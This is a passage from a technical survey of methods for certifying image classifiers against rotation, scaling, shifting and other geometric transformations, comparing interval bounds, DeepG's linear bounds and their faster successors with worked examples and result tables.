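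The NP-hardness result also applies to rotation. Suppose one pixel in an image brightens steadily as the image turns, and the network ignores all the other pixels. That pixel then serves as the single input number. The same argument works for a simple change in brightness, so this hardness comes from the network and not from interpolation.

The complexity results suggest that rotation should be easier to verify than small changes to every pixel, at least for exact verification at a fixed depth, because a rotation has one dimension and a ball of pixel noise around an MNIST digit has 784. Yet Batten and colleagues call robustness to geometric transformations "intrinsically a much harder problem". Rotation is harder in practice because the curve of rotated images has no simple description, so programs replace it with a relaxation that can have hundreds of dimensions. Interval bounds give the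 verifier a box with up to 784 dimensions. Linear bounds keep the common angle but still let each pixel vary somewhat on its own.

### Cases in which the difficulties come apart

If this account is right, the computing time attributed to a step of the argument should disappear when that step doesn't apply. Several other transformations, and one other way of computing a rotation, can be used to test this.

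**Brightness and contrast.** Adding the same amount to every pixel moves the image along a straight line, and changing the contrast as well moves it across a flat surface. The set still contains infinitely many images, but a simple formula describes all the pixels together. A verifier that keeps track of the common parameters can use this set without a relaxation, so it spends all its computing time on the network. (If the program cuts off values below 0 or above 1, each pixel's formula gets one or two kinks.) Networks can still misclassify these images. *TSS* reports that random brightness changes of up to 40% reduced the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier from 74.4% to 21.8%.

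**Whole-pixel shifts and quarter turns.** A shift by up to two whole pixels in each direction produces 25 images, and quarter turns produce four. Because these sets are finite, running the network on every image is enough for a proof. At any angle other than a multiple of 90°, rounding each pixel's new position sends some neighbouring pixels to the same place. *Rotation on the digital plane* (2021) proves that, for most angles, the number of these collisions grows in proportion to the area of the image.

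If a program rotates an image by rounding each source point to the nearest pixel instead of averaging four, the kinks become jumps and no Lipschitz constant exists. Certification is still possible, despite the third step of the argument, because rounding leaves only finitely many different images to test. VeriVis, the program of Pei and colleagues, calculates the angles at which each pixel's path crosses a line halfway between two rows or columns. It merges these angles for all pixels into one list and runs the network on every image that can result. It needs no access to the network's weights, so it also works on commercial image recognition services.

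For rotations of up to 2° in either direction, the paper's results table lists at most 8,370 angles for a 100×100 image, 95,496 for 224×224 and 225,552 for 299×299. (The earlier figure of 95,496 angles for a 299×299 image comes from the paper's introduction, which apparently has the wrong image size.) The breakpoint estimate from the previous section is within 3% of these numbers, so the count does grow with the cube of the image's side. Checking one image on VGG-19, a large ImageNet classifier from 2014, took about 12 minutes on a laptop with a graphics card.

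Listing every possible image, like checking a grid, takes much longer when there are several parameters. VeriVis lets the horizontal and vertical scale vary separately by up to 1%, which gives 244,036 (494²) combinations for a 224×224 image. When transformations are applied in sequence, their counts multiply. Combining this scaling with the 2° rotation would produce about 23 billion images, and checking them at the measured 6 milliseconds per image would take more than four years.

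Ordinary bilinear interpolation also produces a finite number of different images if the program rounds each interpolated pixel to one of 256 brightness levels. The speed limit for pixels from the previous section implies roughly 3 million images at most for an MNIST digit turned by up to 30° either way, and 110 million for a grey 224×224 image turned by up to 2°. Running a small network on 3 million images is feasible. Balunović and colleagues, like the others who certify bilinear rotation, treat pixel values as real numbers, so their set of images is still infinite.

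Shifting an image by a fraction of a pixel involves no sine or cosine, but each pixel value still has kinks as the shift varies. When an image shifts right by a fraction $t$ of a pixel, each new pixel value is $1-t$ times the old value plus $t$ times that of its left neighbour. The same $t$ applies everywhere, so the whole image is a mixture of two whole-pixel shifts. Shifts of up to two pixels to either side therefore form four straight segments. Each segment is convex and has an exact formula, so four runs of a verifier are enough.

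If the image can also move vertically, each shifted image is a weighted average of four whole-pixel shifts. The weights depend on the product of the horizontal and vertical fractions of a pixel, so the shifted images form a curved surface, and the convex hull of the four images contains some mixtures that no shift produces. This description is still far simpler than the one for rotation, but general-purpose tools do not use it. For MNIST digits shifted by up to two pixels in both directions, the attack used by Balunović and colleagues succeeded on 1% of images. DeepG certified 77% of the correctly classified digits, and interval bounds certified none.

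Whether the pixels have their kinks at the same parameter values therefore matters more than the trigonometric functions or the kinks by themselves. A horizontal shift of up to two pixels either way has only three breakpoints, which all pixels share. Scaling has more, but whole rows or columns share each of them, whereas most breakpoints of a rotation affect only four pixels.

### Whether the joint difficulty is proved

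*TSS* describes bounding the interpolation error as "proven to be hard both analytically and computationally", but cites no theorem for it. Perhaps "proven" means only that the task has turned out to be hard, which is a reasonable description of experience with known methods. Similarly, the four-step argument explains why programs that sample, bound and split need so much time, but it does not show whether a different kind of program could be faster.

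None of the works discussed here proves a lower bound specific to interpolated transformations. The NP-hardness results depend on the network, and the evaluation count of Bachoc and colleagues applies to black-box functions. For a single angle and a network of fixed depth, following the curve exactly from switch to switch takes polynomial time, so a proof that interpolation alone makes certification hard would have to involve several parameters.

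## Bounding each arithmetic step with intervals

The cheapest way to bound a rotated image is to run the ordinary rotation program with intervals in place of numbers. For a range of 0° to 1°, the cosine becomes the interval [0.9998, 1] and the sine becomes [0, 0.0175]. Every later step combines intervals by fixed rules. For numbers that are not negative, these are

$$[a,b]+[c,d]=[a+c,\;b+d], \qquad [a,b]\cdot[c,d]=[ac,\;bd].$$

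The source point becomes a small rectangle, and its four weights and the pixel's value each become an interval. Each step is sound, so the final bounds are sound too, and no Lipschitz constant is needed. The network's layers can process intervals in the same way, which is called *interval bound propagation* and takes about as long as running the network twice.

### Weights that no longer add up to one

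The bounds can be very loose even where the image is uniform. In a white patch, all four corner pixels have the value 1. If both coordinates of the source point, $a$ and $b$, lie in [0.4, 0.6], then so do $1-a$ and $1-b$, and each of the four weights lies in [0.16, 0.36]. Adding the weights gives [0.64, 1.44] for the new pixel, although its true value is always 1. Interval arithmetic treats the four weights as independent, so it allows them all to be small or all to be large at once.

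If the two coordinates range over $0.5 \pm h$, the width of the result is

$$4\left[(0.5+h)^2-(0.5-h)^2\right]=8h,$$

and the width is the same anywhere else in the grid cell. Narrower ranges therefore repair the loss, but only in proportion: halving the range halves the error. To get the width down to 0.01, $h$ has to be 0.00125. A source point that moves by 7 pixels per radian in each direction stays within such a small square for about 0.02° of rotation, so a range of 20° needs about 1,000 pieces.

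On a patch of brightness $p$ the width is $8hp$, so a black background costs nothing. That favours handwritten digits over photographs.

The loss also depends on how the formula is written. The version that starts from one corner and adds differences between neighbouring pixels gives exactly 1 on the white patch, because all the differences are zero. In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) instead compute a second interval for each pixel, from the smallest to the largest of the values averaged, and keep its overlap with the first. This works because a weighted average always lies between those two values. Neither method is exact where the image has detail, since $a$ and $b$ still occur several times in the formula and interval arithmetic treats each occurrence as a separate number.

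### One box for many angles

Even exact bounds on every pixel would leave a second loss of precision, because a box lets each pixel vary independently. Singh and colleagues, who gave the first proof of robustness to rotation with interpolation, separated the two losses in an experiment. They took an MNIST image of a 3, allowed noise of up to 0.001 in every pixel, and then allowed any rotation from −45° to 65°. The network had 610 hidden units.

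Their program can split a range of angles into many small parts, compute intervals for each part, and merge the results into one box before calling the verifier, DeepPoly. The merged box is nearly as tight as a box can be, but the verifier must still handle the whole range at once.

| Boxes given to the verifier | Parts merged into each box | Total time | Proof found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 s | no |
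| 1 | 10,000 | 24 s | no |
| 220 | 1 | 5 min 52 s | no |
| 220 | 300 | 7 min 59 s | yes |

With 10,000 parts in one box, the arithmetic loss is almost gone, but the proof fails because the box contains too many images that no rotation produces. With 220 boxes of half a degree each, there are far fewer such images, but the arithmetic makes some of the intervals too wide. The proof therefore needs the rotation range split into boxes and each box split into parts. Merging the parts is much faster than verifying each one separately. Going from 1 to 300 parts per box added about two and a half minutes, whereas 300 times as many verifier runs would have taken more than a day.

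### Writing the rotation as part of the network

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, made the transformation part of the network. Their program, Semantify-NN, puts extra layers in front of the classifier. These layers take only the angle as input and output the pixels of the rotated image. A verifier built for small changes to a network's inputs can then check the longer network.

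This works well for a change of hue, because a few ReLU units reproduce the colour formula exactly. For rotation, the extra layers contain a weight for every pair of an original and a new pixel. Each weight is zero at most angles and rises to as much as 1 within a narrow range. The verifier encloses this spike between two straight lines, and the region between them includes many values the weight never takes at those angles. Mohapatra and colleagues found that good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 would require splitting the angles into about 40,000 ranges, which they considered infeasible.

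Their solution resembles merging boxes. The verifier computes the limits of each unit separately for many small parts of the range, merges these limits, and builds its linear bounds for the network only once. The table gives the average angle up to which this method certified 200 test images, and the average angle at which a grid search first found a failure. The true limit lies between these two angles. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs.

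| Network | Ten merged parts, one verifier run | 100 merged parts per 0.5° range | First failure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 units | 2.5° | 46.2° | 51.4° |
| GTSRB, 4 layers of 256 units | 0.2° | 31.5° | 33.4° |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 units | 0.03° | 14.8° | 37.5° |

There is little room for improvement on the digits and traffic signs, but for the CIFAR-10 photographs, the certified angle is less than half the angle at which the search found failures.

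Using more merged parts per range helps only up to a point. On ten MNIST images and a slightly deeper network, 20 parts per range certified rotations of 50.2° on average when each range covered 0.5°, but only 30° when it covered 3°. Mohapatra and colleagues explain this limit by proving that when a verifier of this type certifies a set of images in a single run, it also certifies their convex hull. In their example, the average of two 3s looks like an 8. If the network classifies that average as an 8, a single run cannot certify both 3s.

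### A verifier fast enough for training

Narrow ranges repair both losses, so speed can make up for loose bounds. Speed also makes it possible to train a network to suit the verifier, because the verifier has to run at every training step. With Semantify-NN's code, computing interval bounds for 256 rotated MNIST images took 33 seconds, or about two hours for one pass through the 60,000 training images. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022), the same computation took 0.0029 seconds on a graphics processor.

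The Fast Geometric Verifier computes the source points and weights once for each range of angles and uses them for every image in the batch, because they depend on the transformation and the image size but not on the pixel values. Earlier programs handled pixels one after another because each source point has different neighbours. Graphics processors are fast only when they can do the same operation everywhere, so the verifier computes an interval for the weight of every original pixel in every new pixel. For MNIST, this makes 784 × 784, or about 615,000, intervals. Typically more than 99% of these are zero. The program keeps only the others, together with their positions and the number that belong to each new pixel, so that it can multiply them by the image and add up the results in one go.

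Yang and colleagues consider a 3×3 image scaled up or down by at most 2%. For the top left pixel of the scaled image, the original pixel in the same place gets a weight in [0.96, 1], its two direct neighbours get [0, 0.02] each, and the diagonal neighbour gets [0, 0.0004]. If these four pixels have the values 0.55, 0.50, 0.53 and 0.49, interval arithmetic gives [0.53, 0.57] for the new pixel. Its true range is about [0.53, 0.55], so the interval is roughly twice as wide as necessary. In this example, 25 of the 81 weights are nonzero.

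The training method, certified geometric training, would ideally penalise the network for its worst possible scores on every small range of angles. With thousands of ranges per image that would take too long, so the program picks one random angle $\theta$ for each batch and bounds the images only from $\theta-\nu$ to $\theta+\nu$. It minimises

$$\kappa\,\ell\big(f(g_x(\theta)),\,c\big)+(1-\kappa)\,\ell\big(\hat f(g_x([\theta-\nu,\theta+\nu])),\,c\big),$$

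where $\ell$ measures the classification error and $c$ is the correct class. The scores $\hat f$ are the worst that the intervals allow, with the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limits for all others. The first term rewards ordinary accuracy on the rotated image. Its weight $\kappa$ falls from 1 to 0.5 during training, while $\nu$ grows from zero. Over many batches, the random angles cover the full range.

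### Results on networks trained for intervals

Yang and colleagues compared the combination with DeepG, which computes linear bounds. The networks used with DeepG had the same architectures but were trained on rotated images with *adversarial noise*, small pixel changes chosen to cause errors. Certified shares are percentages of all test images, including misclassified ones.

| Test | Verifier | Images certified on | Accuracy | Certified | Seconds per image |
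|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30° | Fast Geometric Verifier | 10,000 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 0.00045 |
| MNIST, ±30° | DeepG | 100 | 99.1% | 86% | 19.12 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | Fast Geometric Verifier | 10,000 | 80.5% | 63.2% | 0.465 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | DeepG | 100 | 71.2% | 65% | 78.18 |

On the 100 CIFAR-10 images that DeepG used, the Fast Geometric Verifier also certified 65%. The two results come from different networks as well as different verifiers, so they do not show that intervals are as good as linear bounds. DeepG also cannot use a graphics processor, and its 86% on MNIST is partly due to coarse splitting. Cohen and colleagues certified 98% on the same network with linear bounds over ranges of 1° instead of 6°.

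Training accounts for much of the success. The Fast Geometric Verifier certified 0.04% of CIFAR-10 images on a network trained on rotated images alone, and 38.8% when training added adversarial noise. Interval training against equal noise in every pixel raised the share to 46.4%, but accuracy fell to 62.2%. Geometric training certified more images and kept accuracy higher, probably because its intervals are wide only where a rotation changes the image or where the arithmetic loses precision.

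Geometric training still lowers accuracy somewhat. The network trained on rotated images alone classified 83.7% of unrotated images correctly, compared with 80.5% with geometric training. In a CIFAR-10 test with rotation and shearing (slanting the image by shifting each row in proportion to its height), widening the training ranges raised the certified share from 45.6% to 51.7% but lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 69.8%. Widening them further reduced both.

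The method also runs on larger images. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a wide residual network trained for rotations of up to 5° reached 32.2% accuracy, and the verifier certified 17.4% of images in about a second each. For scaling by up to 2%, accuracy was 33.1% and the verifier certified 21.3% of images. These accuracies are low compared with that of a network without geometric training that Cohen and colleagues took from a verification contest, which classified 59 of their 100 test images correctly.

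The benefit was clearest for a steering network. It predicts a steering angle from a road scene, so the certificate is a range of possible predictions instead of a fixed label. With ordinary training, the certified range for camera rotations of up to 2° was 180° wide, which covers every possible output. Geometric training reduced the range to 5.43° on average and also lowered the error on unrotated images from 6.07° to 5.36°. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, lowered that error further, to 4.85°, but left the certified range at 178°.

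### Networks without such training

Many users want to certify an existing network. Cohen and colleagues ran the Fast Geometric Verifier on DeepG's CIFAR-10 network, which was trained with adversarial noise but without intervals. For rotations of up to 10°, the verifier certified 6% of images when the rotations were split into ranges of 0.002°, and 19% with ranges of 0.0002°. Ranges of 0.00002° raised the share to 23%, but ranges of 0.000002° raised it no further and took 443 seconds per image. Linear bounds over ranges of 1° certified 65% of images in 1.9 seconds each.

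The same happened with other transformations. All the networks in this table lack geometric interval training, and each test used 100 images.

| Test | Best result with intervals | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 23% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1% | 24% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10, shearing ±2% | 23% | 69% |
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 70% | 98% |
| Tiny ImageNet, rotation ±5° | 10% (then out of memory) | 18% |
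| Tiny ImageNet, scaling ±2% | 35% | 36% |
| Tiny ImageNet, shearing ±2% | 47% | 48% |

The tools differ in both stages, since the one with linear bounds also propagates them through the network. Balunović and colleagues had earlier kept the verifier and the splits the same and changed only the bounds on the image. On CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, intervals certified 28.4% of the correctly classified images and linear bounds certified 87.8%, so most of the images that intervals failed to certify were robust. The researchers' attack broke another 10.8%, which left 1.4% undecided.

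On larger networks, the share of images that intervals certify depends heavily on how the network was trained. For rotations of up to 2°, intervals certified 1.3% of images on a residual network trained with adversarial noise, which had an accuracy of 83.8%. They certified 77.8% on another residual network, trained against pixel noise using a verifier during training, but that network's accuracy was only 40.2%.

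### Why narrower intervals stop helping

In exact arithmetic, splitting the ranges finely enough leads to a proof for any robust image, so certification should rise above 23%. The score intervals are at most $G$ times as wide as the widest pixel interval, where $G$ is a fixed number that depends on the network's weights, so they shrink along with the ranges. Linear bounds proved 65 of the 100 CIFAR-10 images robust, so intervals should eventually certify at least those 65.

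Cohen and colleagues give no reason for the plateau. One possible cause is rounding, though this is an inference from the numbers. The verifier runs on PyTorch, which uses 32-bit numbers by default, and between 8 and 16 these are about 0.00000095 apart. When a CIFAR-10 image turns by 0.000002°, even the source point of a corner pixel moves by only 0.00000076. The program can't represent such a small movement accurately, so the two ends of a coordinate's interval round either to the same number or to neighbouring ones. All ten million ranges have to pass, so the ranges whose ends round to different numbers can decide the result. Rounding outwards, as DeepPoly does to stay sound, would also prevent the intervals from shrinking further.

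Rounding could thus explain why the last step on CIFAR-10 brought no improvement. It also fits the scaling test, where the narrowest ranges were smaller than the gap between 32-bit numbers near 1. It does not fit the MNIST result, because the share was already stuck at 70% when the ranges shrank from 0.0025° to 0.00025°, and even at the narrower setting the outer source points still move by about 60 times the rounding gap.

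The remaining images may need much narrower ranges, because $G$ can be enormous in a network whose training did nothing to keep it small. If so, the plateau would end with enough narrowing, except on CIFAR-10, where rounding makes it permanent. But it would then be odd that narrowing the ranges tenfold certified no more of the 100 MNIST images, when linear bounds can certify 28 of those that remained.

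The two tools may also have prepared images differently for DeepG's older networks, for example by normalising the brightness in another way. If so, narrowing the intervals would not close the gap. This would fit the near-equal results for scaling and shearing on Tiny ImageNet, which used a different network, but there is no direct evidence for it. Running the interval tool on single angles would test this explanation. With a range of zero width, the tool should classify the rotated images just as the original network does, so any disagreement would point to the set-up instead of the intervals.

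## Bounding the whole transformation with linear functions

Interval arithmetic loses precision at every step of the rotation program, from the cosine to the final weighted sum. DeepG, the system that Balunović and colleagues built, instead treats the whole computation from angle to pixel value as one function. It evaluates that function at a few angles and encloses its graph between two straight lines.

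Write $I(\theta)$ for the value of one pixel after a rotation by $\theta$. The ideal lower line $w\theta + b$ never exceeds the pixel's value and has the smallest average distance from it:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \frac{1}{\overline\theta-\underline\theta}\int_{\underline\theta}^{\overline\theta}\big(I(\theta)-w\,\theta-b\big)\,d\theta \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\,\theta+b\le I(\theta)\;\text{ for all }\theta\in[\underline\theta,\overline\theta].$$

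DeepG finds the upper line by solving the mirror image of this problem. With several parameters, each line becomes a plane with one slope per parameter. DeepG handles every pixel separately, and when it splits the range of angles, it fits new lines for each part.

### Fitting a line to sampled angles

The condition covers infinitely many angles, so DeepG first picks a finite set of angles at random. It then finds the line that minimises the average gap to the pixel's value at those angles, requiring the line to stay below the value only there. This is a linear program, meaning that both the goal and the constraints are linear, and standard solvers find its exact solution.

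Balunović and colleagues demonstrate this on the MNIST pixel from the earlier sections, for rotation angles $\varphi$ between 0 and $\pi/4$ radians (45°). They sample five angles, and the solver returns the lower line $1.07 - 0.90\,\varphi$. The best upper line for the same samples is $1.02 - 0.25\,\varphi$.

| Turn in radians | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
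| Lower line | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Upper line | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

A straight line's average height over the samples equals its height at their mean position, here 0.38. The solver therefore finds the lower line that is highest at 0.38 without rising above any sample, and this line passes through the samples at 0.1 and 0.7. The upper line must be as low as possible at 0.38 without falling below any sample, and it passes through the samples at 0.2 and 0.4.

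Away from the samples, the lower line is too high in places. At $\varphi = 0$ it is 1.07, which is brighter than white. At $\pi/4$ it is 0.36, while the pixel's true value is about 0.30.

### Searching for the worst violation

To repair the line, the program needs to know the largest amount by which it exceeds the pixel's value anywhere in the range. DeepG uses a Lipschitz search, which, unlike an ordinary optimiser, cannot overlook a higher peak:

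1. The program starts with the whole range as one cell. It computes the violation at the centre and adds half the cell's width times a limit on the slope. The violation cannot exceed this ceiling anywhere in the cell.
2. It takes the cell with the highest ceiling, cuts it into smaller cells, and computes a centre value and a ceiling for each.
3. It keeps track of the largest violation found at any centre, and drops every cell whose ceiling is at most $\varepsilon$ above that.
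4. It stops when no cells are left. The true maximum is then at most $\varepsilon$ above the largest violation found.

For the example pixel, the search finds a violation of 0.08 with a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 0.02. Subtracting both from the line gives

$$1.07 - 0.08 - 0.02 - 0.90\,\varphi = 0.97 - 0.90\,\varphi,$$

which is a valid lower bound at every angle from 0° to 45°. The correction raises the average gap at the samples from 0.09 to 0.19. Even so, the line is much better than an interval. A fixed lower limit could be no higher than 0.30, and the line stays above that for all but the last two degrees or so.

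The search saves most of its work where the line is far below the curve. This pixel lies 2.55 pixels from the centre of the image, so its value changes by at most 3.6 per radian. The violation also includes the line's slope, so it changes by at most 4.5 per radian. Near the maximum, the cells may have to shrink to about 0.009 radians. Around $\varphi = 0.4$, where the line is 0.21 below the pixel's value, the program can drop a cell fifteen times as wide.

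DeepG gets its slope limits by applying interval arithmetic to the derivative of the pixel value function. These intervals are loose too, but they do less harm than in the purely interval-based methods, where they make the bounds on the image loose. In DeepG, a slope limit that is too high makes the program examine more cells, but the final correction remains within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest one possible.

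### What the optimality theorem leaves out

Balunović and colleagues prove that DeepG's lines are asymptotically optimal. For any $\delta > 0$, if the program uses enough samples, then with high probability the average gap of its line is within $\delta + \varepsilon$ of the smallest average gap that any valid line can have. The random choice of samples affects only how tight the line is, because the Lipschitz search makes the line sound for any choice.

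The theorem concerns the average gap of one pixel, and the line with the smallest average gap is not always the best one for the network. In the example, another possible upper line, $1.665 - 1.75\,\varphi$, runs through the samples at 0.5 and 0.7. Its average gap is 0.18, compared with 0.11 for DeepG's line. At $\varphi = 0.1$ it allows a brightness of 1.49, which is useless. But at 0.7 it gives the pixel's exact value, 0.44, whereas DeepG's upper line allows 0.85. If the network comes closest to a mistake after a turn of 0.7 radians, and a brighter pixel would cause that mistake, the line with the larger average gap may be the one that leads to a proof. DeepG cannot take this into account because it chooses the lines without using the network.

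Bringing the lines closer to optimal also helps little beyond a certain point. For rotations of up to 2° combined with scaling of up to 5%, DeepG certified 54.8% of images with 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.1. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 raised the share to 96.5%, while the time to compute the bounds rose only from 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. With 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001, the share rose only to 98.2%, while the time rose to 46.1 seconds.

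### How much the lines gain over intervals

For MNIST digits rotated by up to 30° either way, DeepG certified 87.8% of the correctly classified images and intervals certified 7.1%. Both methods used the same verifier and the same split ranges, and Balunović and colleagues let the interval program refine its bounds until it took about as long as DeepG. The table adds other tests from the same comparison, also as percentages of the correctly classified images. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small grey pictures of clothing.

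| Test | Broken by random attack | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 0.0 | 7.1 | 87.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, scaling ±20% | 11.2 | 19.1 | 70.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, scaling ±3%, rotation ±3°, shearing ±2% | 3.5 | 3.5 | 56.6 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | 5.6 | 0.0 | 54.2 |
| MNIST, scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.0 |

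DeepG also certifies a smaller share of images when transformations are combined. In the last test, which has four parameters, the attack failed on every image, but DeepG could not certify two thirds of them.

DeepG's gain over intervals could come from using linear bounds instead of constant ones, or from bounding the whole transformation at once. To separate these effects, Balunović and colleagues built an intermediate method that computes linear bounds for each addition and multiplication and then combines them. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, intervals certified no images, the intermediate method certified 14%, and DeepG certified 90%. For scaling by up to 4%, intervals again certified none, the intermediate method 23%, and DeepG 75%. Most of the improvement comes from bounding the whole transformation at once.

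DeepG places fewer demands on training than intervals do, but it does not work well on every network. For MNIST digits shifted by up to two pixels, it certified 12% of images on a network with ordinary training and 46.5% on one trained with randomly shifted images. Training with adversarial noise added to the shifted images raised the share to 77%. Balunović and colleagues explain that the gap between the linear bounds acts like noise on the pixels, so the network has to tolerate noise as well as shifts.

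On large networks, the verifier takes most of the time. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 2°, DeepG certified 91.1% of images on a residual network with 312,000 units, compared with 1.3% using intervals. Computing the lines took about 25 seconds per image, and the verifier took another 528 seconds. On a network with 558,000 units, the verifier took 1,652 seconds.

### Several lines for each pixel

A single line fits a curved graph badly over a wide range. Batten and colleagues therefore use several lines on each side, with the highest of the lower lines and the lowest of the upper lines as the bounds:

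$$\max_{j=1,\dots,q}\big(\underline w_j\,\theta+\underline b_j\big)\;\le\; I(\theta)\;\le\;\min_{j=1,\dots,q}\big(\overline w_j\,\theta+\overline b_j\big).$$

Every line has to hold over the whole range, which keeps the enclosed set convex. In the example, the two upper lines $1.02 - 0.25\,\varphi$ and $1.665 - 1.75\,\varphi$ cross at 0.43, and the upper bound follows the flatter line to the left of that point and the steeper line to the right. Adding the steeper line lowers the upper bound at 0.7 from 0.85 to 0.44, while the flatter line keeps the bound useful at 0.1. These figures leave out the final correction, which both lines still need. A second lower line would gain almost nothing here, because the sampled values curve downwards and a straight line between the two ends is already about as high as a convex set allows.

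Finding the best pair of lines is hard because the best place to switch between them depends on the lines, so Batten and colleagues use a heuristic. For the upper bound, they first fit a single lower line, find the sample farthest above it, and divide the samples there. They then fit one upper line to each part, requiring both lines to stay above all the samples. In the example, the farthest sample is the one at 0.4, and the heuristic gives the same two lines shown earlier. A Lipschitz search then corrects each line over its own part of the range, which takes about as long as correcting a single line.

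VENUS, a verifier based on mixed-integer linear programming, takes these bounds as input. It uses a variable that is either 0 or 1 to represent whether each ReLU unit is off or on, and searches through the combinations, excluding many at a time. Given enough time, it either proves that every image within the bounds gets the right label or finds one that does not. It is more precise than DeepPoly but much slower.

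In a test on a convolutional network for MNIST digits, one verifier call covered all rotations of up to 10° either way. Two segments raised the certified share of 50 images from 20% to 48%. The share rose from 18% to 50% for shearing and from zero to 10% for scaling. Although VENUS had more constraints to handle, the tighter bounds let it finish sooner, and the average time for the rotation test fell from 1,447 to 1,044 seconds. On a small two-layer network, where Batten and colleagues tested rotations of only 5°, the share barely rose, from 26% to 28%.

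For that small network, the share of images listed as "falsified", meaning that VENUS found a counterexample, fell from 74% with single lines to 72% with two segments, and the certified share rose by the same amount. Changing the bounds cannot certify an image that the network misclassifies at some angle, so if both tests used the same 50 images, at least one counterexample must have been an image that lies within the looser bounds but that no rotation produces. The remaining 72% may therefore also include images that the network classifies correctly at every angle.

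### How much of the gain comes from the verifier

Batten and colleagues also repeated two of DeepG's tests, this time with split ranges. The shares are again percentages of the correctly classified images.

| Test | DeepG with DeepPoly | Single lines with VENUS | Two segments with VENUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 87.8 | 90.8 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | 54.2 | 65.0 | 66.0 |

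On CIFAR-10, the total gain is 11.8 percentage points, of which 10.8 were achieved with single lines. Batten and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the verifier. VENUS could also use the fact that every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, which the lines do not guarantee. For instance, the upper line in the example starts at 1.02. On MNIST, the second segment accounts for 2.1 of the 5.1 points gained, or two images out of 98.

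The extra segment matters less here than in the test without splitting because the pixel's curve is nearly straight over a narrow range. The jump from 20% to 48% therefore applies to wide ranges, and is weak evidence of how much the segment helps a program that splits them.

### A formula and a fixed grid

DeepG fits its lines with an iterative solver and corrects them with a search in which each step depends on the one before. Neither procedure runs efficiently on a graphics processor. Super-DeepG, which Cohen and colleagues published in April 2026, replaces both and is designed to produce bounds of the same quality.

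The replacement for the solver rests on a simple observation: the best lower line must touch at least one sample. If it ran below all of them, one could raise it by half the smallest gap, which would keep it valid and reduce the average gap. The program can therefore try each sample $p$ in turn as the point of contact. The slope $w$ must then satisfy

$$\max_{k<p}\frac{I_p-I_k}{\theta_p-\theta_k}\;\le\; w\;\le\;\min_{k>p}\frac{I_k-I_p}{\theta_k-\theta_p},$$

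with the samples numbered in order of their angles. The left side keeps the line below the earlier samples and the right side keeps it below the later ones. If the point of contact lies to the left of the mean angle, the largest allowed slope is best, and if it lies to the right, the smallest. (The formula printed in the paper has these two cases the wrong way round, which is presumably a misprint.)

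In the example, the slopes from the sample at 0.1 to the later ones are −0.10, −0.20, −0.48 and −0.90. The smallest is −0.90, which gives the line $1.07 - 0.90\,\varphi$ without a solver. A line that passes through the sample at 0.2 and stays at or below the others would need a slope of at least −0.10 and at most −1.06, so no such line exists. The program makes these comparisons for all pixels in parallel and keeps the best line for each.

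With two parameters, the best plane passes through three samples, and the program tries every set of three. Ten samples give 120 sets, but 1,000 would give about 166 million. The method is practical because a few samples are enough. Cohen and colleagues found no major improvement beyond ten.

Super-DeepG replaces the Lipschitz search with a fixed grid. It divides the range into equal cells, using the formula in the section on computing time to set their number, and evaluates all the centres in one pass. It does more evaluations than DeepG because it includes cells that DeepG would have dropped, but it does not have to finish one evaluation before starting the next.

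| Test | Width of each range | DeepG | Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 1° | 98% in 210.72 s | 98% in 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 1° | 65% in 2,389.70 s | 65% in 7.58 s |
| MNIST, shift of ±1 pixel in both directions | 0.2 pixels | 98% in 460.93 s | 98% in 1.34 s |

The percentages refer to all 100 test images, including misclassified ones, and the times are per image. Super-DeepG was about 527 times as fast as DeepG on the MNIST rotations and 315 times as fast on CIFAR-10. However, Super-DeepG ran on an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor and DeepG on a 20-core Intel Xeon processor. The times also include the verifiers, which differ between the two systems, so we can't tell from the table how much of the speed-up comes from the new formulas. Part of the speed-up does not depend on the hardware, because Super-DeepG's time on CIFAR-10 fell from 7.58 to 1.90 seconds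 when Cohen and colleagues reduced the number of samples, and it still certified the same share of images.

Super-DeepG also handles Tiny ImageNet, which Cohen and colleagues say DeepG and the piecewise method cannot. For rotations of up to 5°, split into 500 ranges, it certified 18% of images in 3.73 seconds each. The network had no geometric training, and the certified images were just under a third of those it classified correctly.

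On networks with certified geometric training, linear bounds have little or no advantage over interval bounds. Both certified about 63% of CIFAR-10 images in roughly a second each. On MNIST, both certified 94%, and interval bounds were about 85 times as fast.

### Narrower ranges or tighter bounds

A program can use extra computing time for better bounds or for more splitting. Cohen and colleagues compared the two on rotated MNIST digits. With ranges of 6°, Super-DeepG certified 86% of images, compared with 91% for the piecewise bounds of Batten and colleagues. With ranges of 1°, Super-DeepG certified 98%, every image that the network classified correctly. It used coarser settings, with ten samples instead of 1,000 and 250 cells instead of 14,500, and took 0.40 seconds instead of 1.14. Increasing the number of cells from 250 to 25,000 made almost no difference with the 1° ranges.

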